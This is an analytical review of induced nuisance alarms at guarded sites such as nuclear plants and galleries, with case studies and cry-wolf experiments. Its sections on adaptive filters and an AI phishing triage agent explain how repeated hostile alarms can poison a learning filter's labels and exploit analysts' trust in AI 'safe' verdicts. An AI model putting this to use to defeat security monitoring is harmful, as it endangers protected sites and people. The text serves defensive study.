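# Deliberately triggered nuisance alarms and their effect on guards and on alarm filters that learn

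## How alarm systems work and what an induced alarm attacks

An induced alarm is one that an adversary sets off on purpose, hoping that the people who receive it will blame an animal, the weather or a faulty sensor. At first the adversary does not enter. After enough of these alarms, the guards may respond slowly or not at all, or somebody may switch the sensor off, and the adversary then enters against a weaker defence. The tactic is old but still in use, as in the 2012 robbery of the National Gallery in Athens. It raises a new problem where software sorts alarms before a person sees them, especially if the software learns from the alarms that operators dismiss. Nuclear sites are a good place to study the tactic because their regulators publish in some detail how an alarm system should work.

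### From sensor to response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's civilian reactors and fuel plants. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical handbook written for the NRC, divides the functions of physical protection into detection, delay and response. Detection consists of sensing, communication and assessment.

A sensor's signal changes when something disturbs a microwave field, bends a fence or interrupts an infrared beam, and the sensor raises an alarm if the change passes a set threshold. The alarm should appear within two seconds at the central alarm station, the staffed room where operators receive, assess and close a site's alarms.

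Before an alarm reaches the operator, it may pass through an alarm filter, which is software that decides which alarms the operator sees. Many sensors already do simple filtering by processing their own signals to tell a person from a moving branch. Newer filters combine data from several sensors. One of them is Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. According to *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026), it uses sources such as radar, lidar and video, and separates intruders from natural causes by the purposeful way people move.

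An alarm that gets through reaches an operator, who has to find out what caused it. NRC's draft guidance *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) calls for a display showing the type of alarm, its location, and video from just before, during and just after the event, with light and sound that continue until the operator acts. If the video leaves doubt, an officer in a guard tower can look at the zone, or another officer can walk to it. NRC's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* lists both among the accepted methods. The operator then either starts a response or dismisses the alarm, closing it as needing no response.

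eCFR's *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, the online text of the federal rules, requires a power reactor to have two alarm stations with at least one operator in each at all times. Neither operator may change the status of a detection point without the other's knowledge and agreement. The site must also record every alarm, its cause and how it was resolved. Bowen and colleagues add that operators should be able to tag each alarm with its cause, and that a daily log of nuisance alarms helps technicians find the sectors that need repair.

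Induced alarms act on the assessment stage. According to the handbook, detection without assessment does not count as detection. Even when a sensor works perfectly, an intruder can go undetected because a person closed the alarm.

### Nuisance, false and induced alarms

NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), the guide now in force, defines a false alarm as one "generated without an apparent cause" and a nuisance alarm as one with an identified cause that poses no threat to the site. NRC staff called the guide technically out of date in the *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, but the 2023 draft revision keeps both definitions word for word. In April 2026, Horowitz still listed the new revision as forthcoming.

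The handbook is less consistent and defines the terms in two ways. In its overview, Bowen and colleagues treat false alarms as nuisance alarms that the equipment itself generates through poor design, bad maintenance or a failed part. Later they use "false" for any alarm with no apparent cause, and "nuisance" for a sensor's reaction to something it was built to sense but that is unrelated to an intrusion attempt.

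An induced alarm is not a false alarm, because it has a cause, and it is not a nuisance alarm, because that cause is hostile. Horowitz restates the NRC's definition of a nuisance alarm to explicitly exclude alarms caused by malicious events. But operators classify alarms by what they can see. They will log a false alarm if the camera shows an empty fence line, and a nuisance alarm if it shows a fox or branches moving in the wind. Under the handbook's definition, an alarm is false if nobody can verify that its cause was a nuisance. An adversary who stays out of sight therefore produces what the handbook defines as false alarms, and the site's records will have no category for induced ones.

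### Why nearly every alarm is harmless

The NRC's design goal for perimeter sensors is a 90 per cent probability of detecting a 35-kilogram person who may be running, walking, crawling, jumping or rolling. A sensor sensitive enough to catch a small person crawling will also produce nuisance alarms. Bowen and colleagues list vegetation, wildlife, wind, rain, snow, fog, lightning and shifting soil among the natural causes, and ground vibration, windblown debris, electromagnetic interference and traffic among the industrial ones. Raising the threshold removes some of these alarms but also causes the sensor to miss some people.

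Sensor location makes the trade-off worse. In the *Locks and Alarms* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson observes that false alarms are fewest close to the protected object, where the surroundings are easiest to control. But guards need early warning to arrive in time, and that comes from sensors at the outer perimeter, where weather and animals are hardest to keep out.

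Real intrusions, meanwhile, are very rare. The measure that brings the two facts together is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real:

positive predictive value = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + harmless alarms)

Suppose a hypothetical site has one intrusion a year and ten harmless alarms a day. A perimeter of ten zones would produce that many nuisance alarms if each zone just met the NRC's design goal of no more than one a day. Operators would receive 3,650 harmless alarms a year, so only about 1 alarm in 3,650 would be real. Better detection of intruders would hardly change that ratio, because the site already detects its one intruder. Cutting the harmless alarms to one a day would raise it to 1 in 366, which explains why sites want filters. At ten harmless alarms a day, however, an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking, or a filter that hid every alarm,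 would be right 99.97 per cent of the time and still miss the intrusion.

A run of alarms from a single zone should raise suspicion, though perhaps not enough to give the adversary away. Suppose that worn or badly adjusted sensors at this site produce 20 unexplained runs a year, and that an adversary produces one every ten years. About 1 run in 200 is then hostile. That makes a run some 18 times as suspicious as a single alarm, but a fault is still by far the more likely explanation. Calling a technician is therefore a sensible response, and the adversary relies on the operator doing so.

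### Denial of service, and the three things it can change

Anderson illustrates the tactic with a burglar who sets off a gallery's alarm on a stormy night and hides. The guards come out and find nothing. Half an hour later the alarm sounds again, the guards stay where they are, and the burglar goes in. Anderson calls false alarms, induced or not, a denial-of-service attack on the response force. The term comes from computer security, where it means an attack that makes a service unavailable without stealing or altering anything, often by flooding it with requests. In this view, an attacker can defeat an alarm without breaking it, by persuading the guards that it has become unreliable.

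Anderson reports that in electronic warfare, radar operators perform worse once the false alarm rate passes about 15 per cent, and adds that most people who respond to intruder alarms work well above that level. His chapter cites no study for the figure, and watching a radar screen is a different job from closing alarms at a desk, so the figure is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a threshold. Many police forces also stop sending a car to a site after a set number of false alarms, typically three to five a year. Anyone who can cause that many alarms can therefore keep the police away until the alarm company or a keyholder has checked the premises.

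Repeated nuisance alarms make gallery guards, police and adaptive filters less responsive, each in a different way. The oldest target is the guard's belief that an alarm is real. After several empty searches, a guard expects the next one to be empty too, and walks more slowly or stays inside. Nobody records this change, which may end with the shift or pass to the next one through a remark at handover.

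Equipment and procedure are a second target. Repeated nuisance alarms can lead someone to switch off the sensor, raise its threshold or stop responding to it, as the police do. These changes last longer than a guard's mood and affect people who never heard the alarms, but they leave a trace. Bowen and colleagues want alarm stations to display any masked zone for as long as it is masked, and the system to log the masking. At reactors, two operators must also agree, but this check is weaker against this tactic than against a corrupt insider, because both operators have seen the same series of nuisance alarms.

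The third target is the model inside an adaptive filter (a filter that keeps updating itself in use). Operators close alarms one at a time, and each closure looks correct, but at the next update the filter becomes more likely to hide alarms of that kind, even though nobody decided to relax. The effect can last after every operator on the shift has left. It may also escape the two-operator rule, which covers changes to the status of a detection point, because the sensor is still switched on and reporting while the filter hides its alarms from the operator.

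### What the tactic is not

Alarm stacking is the technique most similar to inducing nuisance alarms. NRC defines it as causing a large number of alarms over a short period, and lists it among the adversary techniques that assessment has to withstand. Stacking overloads operators who still believe their alarms, so the defence is to increase the system's capacity. The handbook asks for a system that can take eight alarms in two seconds without losing any. Induced alarms can arrive slowly, one every half hour or one a night. Even unlimited capacity would not help then, because the console would deliver every alarm to an operator who no longer takes them seriously.

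Diversion depends on the opposite reaction, because an adversary who starts a fire or sets off an alarm at another building wants the guards to believe it and go there. Attackers have also combined the two ideas on a large scale. Anderson describes a criminal who blew up a telephone exchange, which cut off dozens of shops in London's jewellery quarter and left the response force with more premises than it could visit. Anderson judges such attacks much more powerful than rattling one fence, but they are also much harder to disguise as the effects of bad weather.

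Ordinary alarm fatigue develops without an adversary. Campbell, in *Nuisance Alarms Are More than a Nuisance*, writes from the standpoint of a corporate security manager that frequent invalid alarms make responders distrust the calls they get, and recalls how familiar the radio message "checked area, negative results" is in any command centre. The psychology may well be the same when an adversary triggers the alarms, but the adversary can choose when and where the distrust builds up. The adversary also has less to do at a site where responders already distrust the alarms.

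### Filters that learn, labels and poisoning

A machine-learning filter learns from examples. Developers give it past alarms, each described by measurable features such as duration, signal strength or the path of a moving object, and train a model until its scores separate real alarms from harmless ones. In use, the filter scores each new alarm and hides those below a cut-off. An adaptive filter continues training during use, while a fixed filter does not. Developers in computer security, where analysts receive large numbers of automated alerts, have built adaptive filters for about two decades. *APHRODITE* describes an early one, ALAC, which turned analysts' feedback into new training examples and still sent them a random sample of alerts to judge for themselves. *MAGIC* (2023), a detector of long-running, stealthy intrusions into computer networks, shows why adaptation is attractive. It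 raised about 40 false alarms a day on one dataset when working only at its finest level of detail, and in a separate test, adapting the model to feedback on harmless activity consistently reduced its false positives.

The examples need labels, the recorded answers from which the model learns, and dismissals supply them with little extra work. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes a system that scans software for vulnerabilities and stores each alert that a developer marks as a false positive, then uses the store to retrain its filter. *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (2020) proposes a similar arrangement for network security, in which the system learns from false positives when many similar ones accumulate. The induced-alarm tactic therefore provides the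 repetition that such a system learns from. A nuclear alarm station must record the cause and disposition of every alarm, so its ordinary work also produces a set of labels. Some of them will be wrong, and designers often accept this. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) describes a system that learns the normal pattern of false alarms from logs of all alerts, on the assumption that the few unrecognised attacks among them will hardly matter. That assumption is fair with 1 real alarm in 3,650, but not when an adversary can keep adding mislabelled alarms.

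Data poisoning means corrupting what a model learns by controlling some of its training data or labels. An induced alarm can do this without access to a computer, because the adversary causes the event at the fence and an honest operator labels it wrongly. The damage also depends on intent. *Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (2009), which forecasts which internet addresses will attack a network, distinguishes pollution, meaning accidental false reports, from poisoning by a malicious contributor. When the researchers added random false reports equal to 15 per cent of the total, the number of correct predictions fell by less than 4 per cent. Random errors scatter and partly cancel out, whereas an adversary can concentrate them all in one place. There may still be a limit to how far an adversary can shift the model. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*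 (2010) proves that, for one simple type of self-updating detector, the shift stays bounded if the attacker controls only a limited share of the traffic and updating stops once false positives exceed a set rate.

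## Reported cases of intruders setting off alarms on purpose

The best-documented case is the theft from the National Gallery in Athens on 9 January 2012. Police described the alarms within a day, a government inspector examined the gallery's security that spring, and in 2021 the thief told detectives how he had done it. All three agree that the thief set off the alarms on purpose, but they differ on how the alarms affected the guard.

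### The theft in Athens

The alarms began on the evening of Sunday 8 January. According to police, thieves set them off several times without entering the building, and guards then disabled at least one (Artdaily, *Two Paintings by Pablo Picasso and Piet Mondrian stolen*, 2012). *Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a news report that the staff had first investigated and found nothing.

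Before dawn one day in 2012, a thief entered the National Gallery through a balcony door. In about seven minutes he took a Picasso, a Mondrian and a drawing attributed to Guglielmo Caccia, removing all three from their frames. A sensor in the exhibition area was still working, and its alarm brought a guard, who saw a man running away. The thief dropped a second Mondrian as he fled. Proto Thema's *Break-in at the National Gallery* (2012), published the same day, reported that the alarm went off at 4.52 a.m. and that the guard had suspected nothing until then.

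In April the Greek public service inspector general's office published a report criticizing the gallery's security. Dawn (2012) and Security Magazine's *Serious Security Flaws Blamed for Picasso Heist* (2012) both relied on a summary of it by the news agency AFP. The gallery had not upgraded its security since 2000. It had frequent false alarms, which the inspectors blamed on dead or missing batteries. Cameras did not cover several areas, and there was no money for new tapes. The guards had no radios and were not trained for the job, and a three-day strike had left only one on duty that night.

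Police arrested a 49-year-old builder in June 2021, and Stoilas (2021) reports his confession in *'The biggest mistake of my life'*. The builder had watched the gallery for about six months, learned the guards' habits and knew that the financial crisis had reduced their number. He thought of using the alarm only on the night. He found the balcony doors unsecured, heard a beep when one of them moved, and at first thought he would have to give up. Twenty minutes later he tried again, slipped inside and hid. He heard the guard come and mutter something, and took this to mean that the guard could not work out what was wrong. He then decided to convince the guard that the alarm had a technical fault, and set it off several more times.

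By his own account, he finally entered at about four. Once inside he heard no alarm and, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How a Self-Professed ‘Art Freak’ Pulled Off a Bold Heist*, assumed that the guard had switched it off. The motion sensors were still on. His times are hard to reconcile with the police account, because an entry at four and a seven-minute theft leave most of an hour unexplained before the alarm at 4.52. He may have misremembered after nine years.

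An Athens court convicted him of aggravated theft in January 2023. Greek City Times' *Art thief gets only a suspended sentence for ‘heist of the century’* (2023) reports a six-year sentence, suspended pending his appeal. It also mentions an account in which a second person kept watch, though the thief has always said he acted alone.

### Worn down or drawn away?

In some accounts the alarms were a diversion. DW's *Stolen Picasso recovered from Greek gorge* (2021) reports that the thief set off an alarm at one door to draw the guard away, and the AFP summary of the inspectors' report also describes the repeated alarms as "diverting security". The thief himself, however, said that the guard came to think the alarm was broken.

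The second reading fits the facts better. In the confession, the repeated alarms and the final entry happen at the same balcony door, so a guard who believed the alarm would have walked towards the thief. A guard who took the alarm seriously would also be unlikely to disable it. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, also reported in 2021 that the guard had turned the alarm off. The confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because the suspect gave it nine years later while asking for leniency and could have read the press coverage by then. But the police reported the disabled alarm in 2012, when they had no suspect.

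The guard had lost confidence in one part of the system, which "desensitized" does not quite describe. He did respond to the sensor in the exhibition area, and he probably would not have done so if the night's events had made him indifferent to alarms in general. He arrived only at the end of the theft, so he may have been slow, but no published account shows how long the sensor had been signalling. His loss of confidence was understandable, because the thief had led him to believe, wrongly, that the alarm was faulty, and switching off a faulty alarm is a natural response.

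Flat batteries had already been setting off alarms in Athens, so staff had reason to distrust them before the thief began, and another unexplained series looked like more of the same. At a gallery where alarms almost never ring without cause, several from one door in a single night would be very unusual, and a guard might at least check the lock. The thief also benefited from a door that stayed unlocked after the staff had investigated, and from cameras that could not settle the matter. ANA-MPA's *Man receives 6-year suspended prison sentence for stealing three paintings* reports his testimony that he had not expected the theft to be so easy, which he put down to poor security.

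The Athens theft is therefore good evidence that deliberately triggered alarms can lead a guard to disable a sensor, but poor evidence about what would happen at a well-run site. Better maintenance, a second guard or one working camera might have stopped the theft, and nobody can now determine how much difference each would have made.

### Russborough House

In May 1986, thieves took some of the most valuable paintings in Ireland, including a Vermeer, from Russborough House, a country house near Dublin. According to Essential Vermeer, a website about the painter, they broke in at two in the morning, set off an infrared alarm, and went back outside to hide. The administrator of the collection toured the ground floor, the police arrived, and together they decided it was a false alarm. An hour later the thieves came back and took 18 paintings in six minutes, and nobody noticed the loss until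 almost nine.

Contemporary reports support the central point. Time magazine reported that police searched the premises after the alarm, found nothing amiss and left. In a 21 May 1986 broadcast by RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, a police spokesman maintained that officers had checked the house thoroughly, but accepted that security had broken down somewhere. Other details are uncertain. Essential Vermeer dates the theft to 1 May, which is hard to reconcile with the broadcast, and counts of the stolen paintings range from 15 to 18. The Irish Times' *Stealing beauty* attributes the theft to the Dublin gangster Martin Cahill, as most people do, but calls the exact circumstances "still fairly unclear".

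None of these accounts establishes that the thieves meant to set off the first alarm. They may have tripped the beam by accident, hidden, and entered again when the police drove away. It is also unclear why nobody came after the second entry, since a sensor that had worked an hour earlier should have worked again. Russborough is still useful because a single alarm was enough to mislead the responders, before they had time to grow tired of alarms. They searched, found no cause, and took that as proof that there had been no intruder.

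Burglars can also make the alarm system appear to fail. In *Locks and Alarms*, Anderson describes an attack on an alarm's communications, after which the staff find no intruder and leave the repair until morning. He calls this more or less the standard way to attack a bank vault. He cites no particular case for this claim, so it is best read as an expert's view of common practice.

### Two military precedents

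The oldest well-known example is Alexander the Great's crossing of the Hydaspes, now the Jhelum in Pakistan, in 326 BC. Arrian's *Anabasis of Alexander* describes how Alexander's cavalry rode noisily along the bank night after night as if about to cross. King Porus at first marched his elephants along the opposite bank to meet them. When no crossing followed, he stopped and left scouts to watch the river. Alexander then crossed upstream on a stormy night. The scouts detected the crossing, much as the inner sensor did in Athens, and reported it, but too late for Porus to hold the bank. Arrian wrote more than four centuries later and relied mainly on men who had served under Alexander, so his account of what Porus believed is partly a guess by the winning side.

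In February 1942 the German navy moved a squadron from France through the English Channel to the North Sea. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* describes how, over three days, the Germans gradually increased the electronic noise on British radar until operators could not tell real targets from the background. Twenty-one warships got through. This was jamming rather than a series of false alarms, but like deliberate nuisance alarms, it slowly changed what operators accepted as normal.

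The jamming was only part of the explanation. According to the RAF, low cloud and poor visibility had also hampered the morning's air patrol. A new type of radar at Swingate, near Dover, did get a solid plot of the ships, but the British at first took even this clear signal for something harmless, air-sea rescue aircraft.

### When an institution stops responding

Unlike guards, police forces set a written limit on the false alarms they will tolerate, usually three to five a year, regardless of who caused them. A shop that has two false alarms in an ordinary year is only one to three short of the limit, and bad weather or a careless employee may cause the rest.

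The policy makes sense for the police, because a force that answered every call would spend most of its time at empty buildings. Anderson points out that the alarm industry's success greatly increased the number of alarms, which made police less tolerant of false ones. But the policy harms the few sites that intruders are actually targeting, especially those without their own guards at night, where Anderson considers induced alarms particularly effective.

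Such a policy is also harder to reverse than a guard's mistake. In Athens, one man made the mistake in one night, and his successor could have corrected it by switching the alarm back on. Under a police policy, the owner may have to satisfy the force that the alarm is reliable again before officers will respond. Many forces soften this by giving priority to alarms that the alarm company has confirmed by remote video. This restores the assessment step, but the response then depends on what a camera can show.

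### Repeated login prompts

A digital version of the tactic is "MFA fatigue". With multi-factor authentication (MFA), a user approves each login on a phone as well as giving a password. An attacker who has stolen the password tries to log in repeatedly, sending the user a new request each time. Uber described such an attack on its own systems in September 2022. The intruder had a contractor's password and kept trying to log in until the contractor, who had at first refused the requests, accepted one.

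As at the gallery, repetition wore down the person whose judgement the system depended on. But a guard lets an intruder in by doing nothing, whereas the contractor had to press a button. Some people may press it just to make the phone stop, without deciding whether the request is genuine.

An unexpected login prompt is also much stronger evidence of an attack than a fence alarm, which foxes or wind can set off. Unless the user's own device is trying to reconnect or somebody has mistyped an account name, the password has probably leaked. A company can therefore treat a few refused prompts as an attack, but guards get too many unexplained fence alarms to treat each one that way.

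### The failures nobody reports

These cases show that the tactic has worked, but not how often it works, because failed attempts leave little trace. If newspapers reported five successful thefts by this method, there could have been six attempts, which would mean the tactic usually works, or five hundred, which would mean it nearly always fails. If the Athens thief had given up at two in the morning, the gallery would have had at most a note about a faulty door alarm.

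Some successes also go unrecorded, because thieves often aren't caught and investigators may then never learn that the earlier alarms were deliberate. Other stories circulate without evidence. Readers of Schneier's post added several, including one about a Swedish bank vault where guards supposedly switched off a section of the alarm that they thought was defective, though the reader who told it gave no source.

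*The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015), a study of 23 high-value robberies and burglaries for Sandia National Laboratories, provides some direct evidence that popular accounts leave out failed heists. The researchers compared their cases with seven popular lists of famous heists in books, magazines and broadcasts. On average, a case appeared in two of the seven lists. Five of the 23 heists had failed, and none of those five appeared in any list.

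Their study also suggests that the tactic may be unusual. Thieves used deception in 21 of the 23 cases, and in ten they threatened guards or employees who held keys or combinations. Diversions included decoy cars and fake bombs, but the published lists of known methods contain no induced alarms. Thieves who steal tens of millions of dollars seem to prefer corrupting or threatening an insider to waiting for a guard to stop taking alarms seriously.

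That absence is weak evidence. The cases are notorious crimes rather than a random sample, the Athens theft is not among them, and at least one method is unknown because the crime is unsolved. Even a random sample of 23 would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing a tactic that thieves used in 12 per cent of such robberies.

### Nuclear sites

None of the cases above happened at a nuclear site. One reader of Schneier's post claims that a former US Navy commando used this method to get into nuclear plants, but offers no evidence. By the time of the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, guards there had grown used to nuisance alarms, but the protesters who broke in had not caused them.

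Nuclear security researchers have long had to rely on cases from other fields. Reinstedt and Westbury (1980), in *Major Crimes as Analogs to Potential Threats to Nuclear Facilities and Programs*, used a database of non-nuclear crimes because there was so little crime against nuclear targets. Lafleur gave a similar reason for the heist study in Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia report draws lessons learned from ‘perfect heists’ for national security*: attacks on nuclear materials are, fortunately, extremely rare, so there is little history to learn from. A lack of public cases is also weaker evidence that intruders don't set off alarms on purpose at nuclear sites than it would be for galleries. An art theft makes the news because a painting is missing, but a series of unexplained alarms at a nuclear plant, with no intruder found, would be recorded in a log that outsiders never see.

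## Experiments on how people respond after false alarms

The reported cases each involve a few people on one night, so they cannot show how many guards would have kept responding. Experimenters can count responses across many people, and they know which alarms are real. Most of their work concerns the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after experiencing false ones. These researchers use "false alarm" for any alarm without a real threat behind it, including what an alarm station would log as a nuisance alarm.

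### Matching the odds

For *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to every alarm or to none. The alarms varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with an insistent one. Bliss (1993) reports in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the paper, that urgency and the difficulty of the main task had modest but significant effects on response rates.

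Psychologists call it probability matching when people respond to about the same proportion of alarms as are true. This habit produces more mistakes than a simpler policy would. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true and a person who cannot tell which ones responds to a quarter of them at random. That person will be right 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while someone who ignored every alarm would be right 75 per cent of the time.

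Being right most often is a poor goal, however, when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If a needless response costs F and a missed intrusion costs M, then responding is the better choice whenever

share of alarms that are real > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed intrusion and a wasted response are equally bad, responding is the better choice only when an alarm is more likely to be real than false. At the hypothetical site where 1 alarm in 3,650 is real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile if a missed intrusion is more than 3,649 times as bad as a wasted response. If each wasted response takes a guard five minutes, 3,649 of them take about 300 hours, and a theft of nuclear material would be far worse than losing that time. An operator who matched the response rate to the share of alarms that are real would respond to only 1 alarm in 3,650, and would have the same chance of responding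 to the real one.

An average that looks like probability matching can also come from individuals who respond very differently. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. A monitor flagged containers that might be faulty, and the students had five seconds to send each one for rework or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic for another task. For every student, the monitor flagged 80 per cent of the faulty containers and 40 per cent of the good ones. The researchers varied only the proportion of faulty containers, so that between 10 and 90 per cent of alarms were true, and told the students the figures after a practice round.

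When 10 per cent of alarms were true, students ended up responding to about 16 per cent of all alarms on average, so their response rate seemed to roughly match the share of true alarms. But few individual students behaved like the average. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to nearly all.

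The students who gave up on the alarms had good reason to. A wrong response and a wrong omission each lost them two points, and ignoring the alarms left more time for arithmetic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people readily abandon an unreliable alarm when a miss is penalized no more heavily than a wasted response, but weaker evidence about guards, for whom a miss could be catastrophic. Manzey and colleagues recommend that operators in high-risk settings be required to respond to every alarm they cannot check, instead of deciding for themselves. Airline pilots must already do this when their collision-avoidance system sounds.

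People may also slow down before they stop responding. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and others in which people responded promptly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25 per cent were. In the driving experiment *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, however, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

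### When people can check the alarm

Operators at alarm stations rarely have to guess whether an alarm is real, because they can usually check a camera. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new students a similar way to check, a button that opened a heat image of the container. The image was always accurate, but checking it took about eight seconds and interrupted the students' arithmetic.

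The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90 per cent of alarms were false, no student ignored more than 90 per cent of them, and checking was by far the most common response. Students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions about them. Decisions were right 98 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of alarms were true, but only 82 per cent of the time when 70 per cent were true, because students who trusted the alarms more checked them less. Frequent checking also meant that students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about a fifth less arithmetic than those in the first experiment.

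The researchers then tried to bring the effect back. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds did little, and only 3 of another 60 students ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. When the researchers added a third task, students whose alarms were 10 per cent true ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90 per cent. An operator who has a camera but also has to answer radios, open gates and fill in logs may therefore start to ignore alarms again.

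The result is less reassuring against an adversary who hides from the camera, because the heat image in the experiment was never wrong. Being able to check an alarm protects against inattention, but it reveals a hidden intruder only if the check can detect him. An operator who diligently checks ten induced alarms may find nothing each time, and become more convinced after each check that the sensor is at fault. The police at Russborough House did check, and their search misled them.

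### Rarer threats and security tasks

Even the least reliable alarms in these experiments were true 10 per cent of the time, hundreds of times more often than at the hypothetical site. Psychologists who study visual search have tested rarer targets, and find that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rarer, which they call the prevalence effect. Speed, Woo and colleagues, in *Human Factors in Security*, tested this effect at Sandia with alarm stations in mind. Student interns looked at 1,000 images over about two and a half hours, searching for a perfect letter T among Ls and misshapen Ts. Depending on the group, a target appeared in half of the images, in 1 in 10, in 1 in 100, or only in the last one. In the last group, 1 of 13 people found it.

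Rarity cannot be the whole explanation for that figure. *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Woo and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides by the same team, reports that nobody in the 1-in-10 group found the final target either, although they had seen about a hundred others. The team could not say why. The task was also very hard, since people found only about half the targets even when every second image had one. A more reliable result is that participants leaned towards answering "no target" and seldom reported one that was not there.

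In a later study from the same laboratory, *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021), Speed, Wheeler and colleagues showed participants 1,000 alarms from a simulated perimeter and asked whether each was an attack or a nuisance caused by birds, other animals or weather. Participants could watch the five seconds before and after each alarm, as well as a live view. The researchers wanted security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff. They had results from 12 people, and the attacks were too easy to spot. Participants' bias towards "no threat" still varied with the share of attacks, as the team expected. This experiment is the most like work in an alarm station, but with so few people it can support only a tentative conclusion.

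Speed and colleagues argue from the letter-search results that requiring operators to clear every alarm may harm detection, which seems to contradict the advice to give binding orders. Their experiment did not test that claim, because every participant had to answer every trial. Both positions could be partly right, since an order can make operators respond to every alarm without making them look carefully after many false ones.

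An experiment in computer security provides evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) asked participants to decide which of 50 alarms from a simulated intrusion-detection system to escalate to a senior analyst. Each alarm reported logins to one account from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. Most of the 51 people in the analysis were students with little experience. The group whose alarms were 96 per cent false caught 98 per cent of the true ones, compared with 84 per cent in a group whose alarms were half false. But the first group had only two true alarms, and Roden had designed one of them to be obvious.

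Layman and Roden (2023) corrected this account in a later paper on the same experiment, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They put the higher false alarm rate at 86 per cent, apparently because they had reclassified five alarms as true. They found no significant difference in the share of true alarms that the two groups caught. The group with more false alarms took about 40 per cent longer. For the median member of that group, 33 per cent of escalated alarms were true, compared with 80 per cent in the other group.

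Most of that last gap is arithmetic, because a person who catches 78 per cent of true alarms and wrongly escalates 20 per cent of false ones would score about 80 per cent in one group and 39 per cent in the other without behaving differently. The longer time is harder to explain away and suggests that participants made more effort rather than giving up.

Conditions in the experiment favoured diligence. Participants were not told how many alarms were false or whether their answers were right, so they had less chance to learn distrust. They had no competing task, the session lasted less than an hour, and escalating an alarm had no downside for them. One participant in the group with more false alarms admitted to escalating doubtful cases to avoid missing a threat. A guard, by contrast, has to walk to the fence, often at night, and finds out each time that nobody is there.

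The effect may also appear only when attacks are rarer. Roden describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 30 people each examined 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. Detection was worst in the 1 per cent group. Attacks are far rarer than that at an alarm station, so the absence of an effect at 86 per cent false alarms is weak evidence that guards there would be unaffected.

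### Trusting silence

Researchers, following the psychologist Joachim Meyer, divide dependence on an alarm system into compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (staying passive when none does). In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed events mainly reduce reliance. A guard who no longer believes the alarms may therefore still assume that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds.

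The chemical-plant experiments mostly support this separation. In the first, students in the three groups with the fewest bad containers let almost every unflagged container pass, however many false alarms they had received. Missed events had a stronger effect. When students could check containers, they checked almost no unflagged ones if 98 per cent of silences were correct, but about 40 per cent of them if 93 per cent were correct. Manzey and colleagues note that some other studies found that false alarms also reduce reliance, so the two may not be fully independent.

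Induced alarms act on compliance when they reach a person directly. When a filter screens the alarms first, reliance matters too, because the operator has to notice when the filter has hidden a real one. The students could adjust because they knew how often the system missed a bad container. At a site with one intrusion a year, an operator could trust the filter's silence for years without seeing it fail, and would have little reason to start checking.

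*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the best recent evidence. It reports a trial that Microsoft ran on its own product, which sorts emails reported by staff as possible phishing, meaning messages that try to trick the reader into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the AI's verdict and its reasons, and knew that about 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Because the AI had made no mistakes on these emails, the researchers planted some, giving each analyst one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict.

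Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict from the AI missed the threat 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the control group on the same kind of email. A false "malicious" verdict made little difference. Analysts agreed with it 54 per cent of the time, and the control group made the same mistake 48 per cent of the time, a gap that could easily be chance. Analysts with the AI also spent more time on malicious emails than the control group did. So they were willing to question the AI when it raised an alarm, but much less willing when it labelled an email safe. The verdict may not explain the whole difference, because the AI had also moved suspicious emails to the front of the queue, while the control group saw its emails in random order.

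Bono concludes that analysts need not see the emails that the AI judges harmless, since they would mostly agree with it. The product already closes those emails without showing them to anyone. This saves much time, and with the AI's real accuracy on these emails it would have lost nothing. But 54 per cent of analysts still caught the threat despite the false verdict, which they could not have done if the system had hidden the email. The planted errors were also random, whereas an adversary who learned what the AI tends to call harmless could send more of it. The loss would then be larger than an estimate based on the average error rate.

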